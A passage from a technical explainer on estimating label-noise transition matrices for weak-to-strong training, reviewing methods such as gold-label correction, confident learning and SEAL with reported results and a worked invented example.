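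*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* uses a set of inputs for each class instead of a single input. It selects a set in which nearly all inputs have that class as their weak label, then counts how often the other labels occur. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of weak labels. But the guarantee assumes that label noise depends only on the class. In the invented example, the method would also select easy inputs, and more data would reduce the uncertainty around its estimated flip rate of 4%.

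### Estimating the matrix from gold labels

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, used gold labels instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the weak labels, so that it predicts how the supervisor would label any input.
2. For each true class, take the n gold examples of that class and average the classifier's predictions. This average is the class's row of the matrix.
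3. Train a new model on all the data, with forward correction on the weak labels and the ordinary loss on the gold ones.

In symbols, the second step is

estimate of P(weak label | class) = (1/n) Σ P(weak label | xᵢ)

The estimate assumes that the weak label doesn't depend on the true label once the input is known. This holds if every input has one correct label, or if the supervisor sees only the input. The estimate does not require class-level noise. With a random sample of gold examples, the method would correctly find an average of 14% in the invented example. The method assumes class-level noise only in the third step, when training applies that average to every input.

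Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on labels from a weak classifier, which is close to the weak-to-strong setup. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs, flattened its predicted probabilities, and sampled labels from them. Only 40% of these labels were correct. The table gives the error rates of models trained on them.

| Share of data with gold labels | No correction | Matrix from weak labels | Matrix from weak labels, gold labels left uncorrected | Matrix from gold labels, gold labels left uncorrected |
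|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.3% | 28.1% | 30.9% | 26.9% |
| 5% | 27.1% | 26.6% | 25.5% | 21.9% |
| 10% | 25.9% | 25.1% | 22.9% | 19.2% |

The gold-label matrix clearly helped once 5% of the data had gold labels. With 1%, or about 500 images, it lowered the error by only 1.4 points. Gains were far larger on artificial class-level noise. When the researchers flipped each class's labels to another class, at rates from 0% to 100%, the average error with 5% gold labels fell from 53.3% to 6.6%.

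The weak classifier's errors depended on the input, so the method does not need class-level noise to be useful. But the labels were drawn at random from flattened probabilities, which scatters errors widely. Even without correction, the new model was right on about 72% of test images, so the correct label was probably the most common one for most kinds of image. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about groups in which most labels are wrong.

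### Confident learning

Some methods use the class-level model to find and remove wrong labels. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) train networks on part of the noisy data and record their predictions on the rest. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the networks give to that class among the examples labelled with it. If an example has another label but its probability for the class reaches the threshold, the method counts it as a mislabelled member of that class. If several classes qualify, the method picks the most probable one.

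Rescaling these counts to match the number of examples with each label gives an estimate of the transition matrix. The default version then deletes the examples it counted as mislabelled and trains a new model on the rest. To make up for the deletions, it gives more weight to classes that lost more of their examples.

In the invented example, these steps give a threshold of 0.84 for both classes if the networks have learned each group's label frequencies exactly. Only easy inputs reach it, with a probability of 0.96 for their true class. Hard inputs reach only 0.65, and shortcut-breaking inputs have 0.80 for the wrong class. The method therefore finds the 300 wrong labels on easy inputs and none of the other 1,100 wrong labels.

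A more damaging variant uses the estimated matrix to decide how many labels to delete from each class, then deletes the labels to which the networks give the lowest probability. The estimated flip rate is again 4%, so it deletes 400 of the 10,000 labels. The first 300 are the wrong labels on easy inputs. The next 100 are the correct labels on shortcut-breaking inputs, because the networks give those labels a probability of only 0.20. This leaves only wrong labels on the shortcut-breaking inputs.

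Northcutt and colleagues prove that the default version finds all the label errors if label noise depends only on the class and the inaccuracies in the networks' probabilities are too small to move an example across a threshold. The invented example violates both conditions. They defend the class-level assumption by noting that people are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. This shows that errors depend on the class, but it doesn't rule out other influences.

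### The case for class-level models

Class-level models often work in practice, and researchers have other good reasons to keep using them. Patrini and colleagues expected the class-level assumption to suit narrow classes such as dog breeds, which an untrained person may be unable to tell apart in any photograph. The human labels for CIFAR-100 partly support this, since about half of its narrow classes passed the test of class-level noise.

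A class-level matrix is also small, with only 90 free entries for ten classes. In an input-dependent matrix, each of those entries is a function of the input.

The stronger argument is that weak labels alone cannot determine those functions. In the invented example, 20% of the weak labels on shortcut-breaking positives are positive, but the share would be the same if those inputs were negatives with a flip rate of 20%.

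A class-level matrix has a milder version of this problem. Without a further assumption, such as that perfect examples exist, noisy labels on clear-cut inputs can look the same as correct labels on uncertain inputs.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise*, consider the class-level assumption clearly invalid in complex real-world settings. They instead assume that each input has one part that determines its true label and another that affects how people mislabel it. They prove that the transition matrix can be identified if a network can recover the second part. Cheng and colleagues' assumption that similar inputs have similar matrices makes the estimate more stable, but it cannot be used to tell which label is correct for a whole group of similar inputs.

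Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network*, assume an upper limit on the flip rate. They first collect inputs for which the predicted probability of one weak label is above

(1 + upper limit) / 2

They treat that label as correct for those inputs, regardless of their weak labels. They then train a second network on these examples to predict a transition matrix for any input.

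In the invented example, the result depends heavily on the assumed limit. The highest flip rate is 80%, so a correct limit would put the threshold at 90%. Only easy inputs would pass, and the second network would have to estimate the other groups' flip rates from examples with a flip rate of 4%. If the developer assumed a limit of 50%, the threshold would be 75%, and the shortcut-breaking inputs would also pass, with their labels reversed.

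Another option is to collect more labels for each input. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three informative labels are necessary and sufficient to identify an input's matrix, where "informative" means that the matrix is invertible. The labels must also be drawn independently. This could work with several human annotators, but a fixed model gives the same answer every time, so asking it again adds no information.

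### Tests on real and simulated noise

*Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) tested the class-level model on Clothing1M, a million photographs from shopping websites with labels taken from the surrounding text. About 38% of the labels are wrong, according to the accuracy figure in *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020).

Their test uses the fact that class-level errors are unpredictable once we know the true class. The best possible guess at a noisy label is then the most common label for the class, so no classifier can have an expected error against noisy labels below

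1 − Σ (share of class) × (largest entry in the class's row of the matrix)

For Clothing1M this floor is 38.2%. Chen and colleagues trained a network on half of the noisy data, and it disagreed with only 16.1% of the noisy labels in the other half. They calculated that the probability of such a result under class-level noise would be below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. The calculation treats the estimated matrix as exact, but an error in the matrix is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 percentage points.

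The invented example would fail this test by a smaller margin. Its floor is 14%, and a student that learns the most common label in each group disagrees with 11% of the weak labels. A developer could detect that difference with about 1,700 held-out weak labels, but only if they already knew the average flip rate precisely.

Chen and colleagues then simulated errors on hard images. They trained a network on correct labels, averaged its predictions over all epochs, and selected the images with the highest average probability for a wrong class. They changed only those images' labels, to that wrong class. The table compares the accuracy of ordinary training, forward correction, and their own method, SEAL, which repeatedly replaces each label with the network's average prediction during training and then trains a new network.

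| Wrong labels | MNIST, no correction | MNIST, forward | MNIST, SEAL | CIFAR-10, no correction | CIFAR-10, forward | CIFAR-10, SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 96.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% |
| 20% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 93.6% | 86.3% | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 76.3% | 88.5% | 80.9% | 78.9% | 85.3% |
| 40% | 65.8% | 68.3% | 80.7% | 75.7% | 71.1% | 83.0% |

Forward correction made almost no difference when up to 20% of the labels were wrong. At 40%, it helped by 2.5 points on MNIST and hurt by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10. The researchers estimated its matrix from the noisy labels, so part of the poor result may come from a bad estimate rather than from averaging over inputs.

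*Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020) reports a similar result for forward correction but better results for another class-level method. With half of the labels wrong, accuracy was 54.8% without correction and 53.3% with forward correction. T-Revision, which also uses one matrix for all inputs but adjusts it during training, reached 59.3% and beat training without correction at all five noise levels. One version of the paper's own method, which builds each input's matrix from matrices for its parts, reached only 53.6% at the highest noise level. A class-level model can therefore be useful even when its assumption is false, and an input-dependent model is not necessarily better.

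Results on the real labels of Clothing1M are also modest. Patrini and colleagues give the figures for correction and gold labels, Chen and colleagues give the figure for SEAL, and *Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise via a Universal Probabilistic Model* (2021) gives the remaining one.

| Method | Use of 50,000 gold labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 68.9% |
| Backward correction | To estimate the matrix | 69.1% |
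| Forward correction | To estimate the matrix | 69.8% |
| SEAL | None | 70.6% |
| Input-dependent probabilistic model | None | 74.0% |
| Training on gold labels only | For training | 75.2% |
| Forward correction, then finetuning on gold labels | For both | 80.4% |

With 50,000 gold labels to estimate the matrix, forward correction gained less than one point. Training on those gold labels alone beat every method in the table that trained only on the million noisy labels. Patrini and colleagues did not finetune an uncorrected model on the gold labels, so we cannot tell how much correction contributed to the final 80.4%. The input-dependent model beat forward correction by 4.2 points but beat PENCIL, an earlier method, by only 0.5.

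Choosing which examples to keep does not avoid the problem. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that such methods do not rely on the class-level assumption but can still perform considerably worse when errors depend on the input. One reason, according to Chen and colleagues, is that even a filter that kept every correct label and no wrong ones would leave out the kinds of input that the supervisor always gets wrong.

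### What 400 gold labels reveal

Suppose that a developer in the invented example can afford 400 gold labels and chooses the inputs at random. Comparing them with the weak labels gives the average flip rate to within about 3.4 percentage points, at 95% confidence:

1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 / 400) = 0.034

Averaging a classifier's predictions, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, would reduce this to about 1.9 points if the predictions were accurate, but only about 20 of the 400 inputs would come from the shortcut-breaking group.

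Twenty labels are enough to show that something is wrong if the developer looks at them separately. If the true flip rate is 80%, there is only about a 0.3% chance that half or fewer of the 20 weak labels will be wrong. But it is hard to know that these 20 inputs belong together, and when they are mixed in with the other 380, their errors only raise the average.

If a difficulty score could sort the inputs into the three groups in advance, the developer could choose how many to label in each. The table gives the resulting margins of error in percentage points.

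| Gold labels for easy, hard and shortcut-breaking inputs | Average flip rate | Easy | Hard | Shortcut-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 300, 80 and 20 (random) | ±3.4 | ±2.2 | ±10.5 | ±17.5 |
| 224, 145 and 31 (best for the average) | ±2.6 | ±2.6 | ±7.8 | ±14.1 |
| 134, 133 and 133 (equal) | ±3.0 | ±3.3 | ±8.1 | ±6.8 |

Sampling equal numbers from each group gives a much better estimate for the shortcut-breaking group and a slightly better average than random sampling. But the developer must weight each group by its share of the data, because pooling the 400 labels without weights would give an average flip rate of about 40%.

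Real difficulty scores do not sort inputs so neatly, and using a poor one can be worse than using none. The supervisor in the example is as confident on shortcut-breaking inputs as on easy ones. If the developer used all 400 labels on the 2,000 lower-confidence inputs, none would come from the shortcut-breaking group. Splitting the labels evenly between the two confidence levels would yield 12 or 13 from that group, fewer than random sampling would yield.

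Disagreement with a stronger model would work better here. Suppose the developer has a model as accurate as the gold-trained one in the example, with errors that are independent of the supervisor's within each group. This model and the supervisor disagree on about 14% of inputs. Using 200 gold labels on those inputs and 200 on the rest would yield about 44 shortcut-breaking inputs. Most of the 160 shortcut-breaking inputs that both models get wrong would still go unchecked, because they look like any other case of agreement.

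### Correction by group

With a separate flip rate for each group, the formula recovers the right answer in all three groups of the example. For shortcut-breaking positives,

(0.20 − 0.80) / (1 − 2 × 0.80) = 1

The estimate does not have to be precise, because any estimate above one half reverses the majority. An estimate of 65% instead of 80% would still lead to the right class, but one below one half would make the mistake worse.

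The Waterbirds figures from Liu and colleagues show the same effect on real images. Their briefly trained network mislabelled 88% of waterbirds on land, so only 12% of the weak labels for those images are "waterbird". Correcting with the class-average error rates, about 17% for waterbirds and 2% for landbirds, leaves that figure at 12%. Correcting with the error rates for land backgrounds, 88% and 0.1%, raises it to 100%. The developer needs to know only the background, which is visible in the photograph, not each bird's true class. But the student must be able to distinguish images with a 12% chance of the label "waterbird" from images with a 0.1% chance.

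Each group needs its own gold labels. Estimating an 80% flip rate to within 5 points takes about 250. If the group makes up 5% of the data and the developer cannot recognize it in advance, getting those 250 means labeling about 5,000 randomly chosen examples. Ten classes and three groups give 270 flip rates to estimate, so 400 gold labels would provide fewer than two for each.

Correction also magnifies chance variation in the weak labels, because it divides by 1 − 2r, where r is the flip rate. For the hard group it multiplies that variation by 3.3, so the student needs about 11 times as many weak labels for the same precision. At a flip rate of one half, the weak labels carry no information, so no correction can work. A trust function could estimate a flip rate for each input instead of each group, but those tested so far were least reliable on hard problems.

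All of these calculations treat errors within a group as random. But if the weak supervisor is a fixed model, it gives each input one label, and a student that has learned those labels exactly predicts a positive share of 0% or 100% for each input, not 20%. Correcting with the average flip rate then changes nothing. Correcting with the group's own rate reverses every label in the shortcut-breaking group, which fixes the 400 wrong labels but makes the 100 correct ones wrong.
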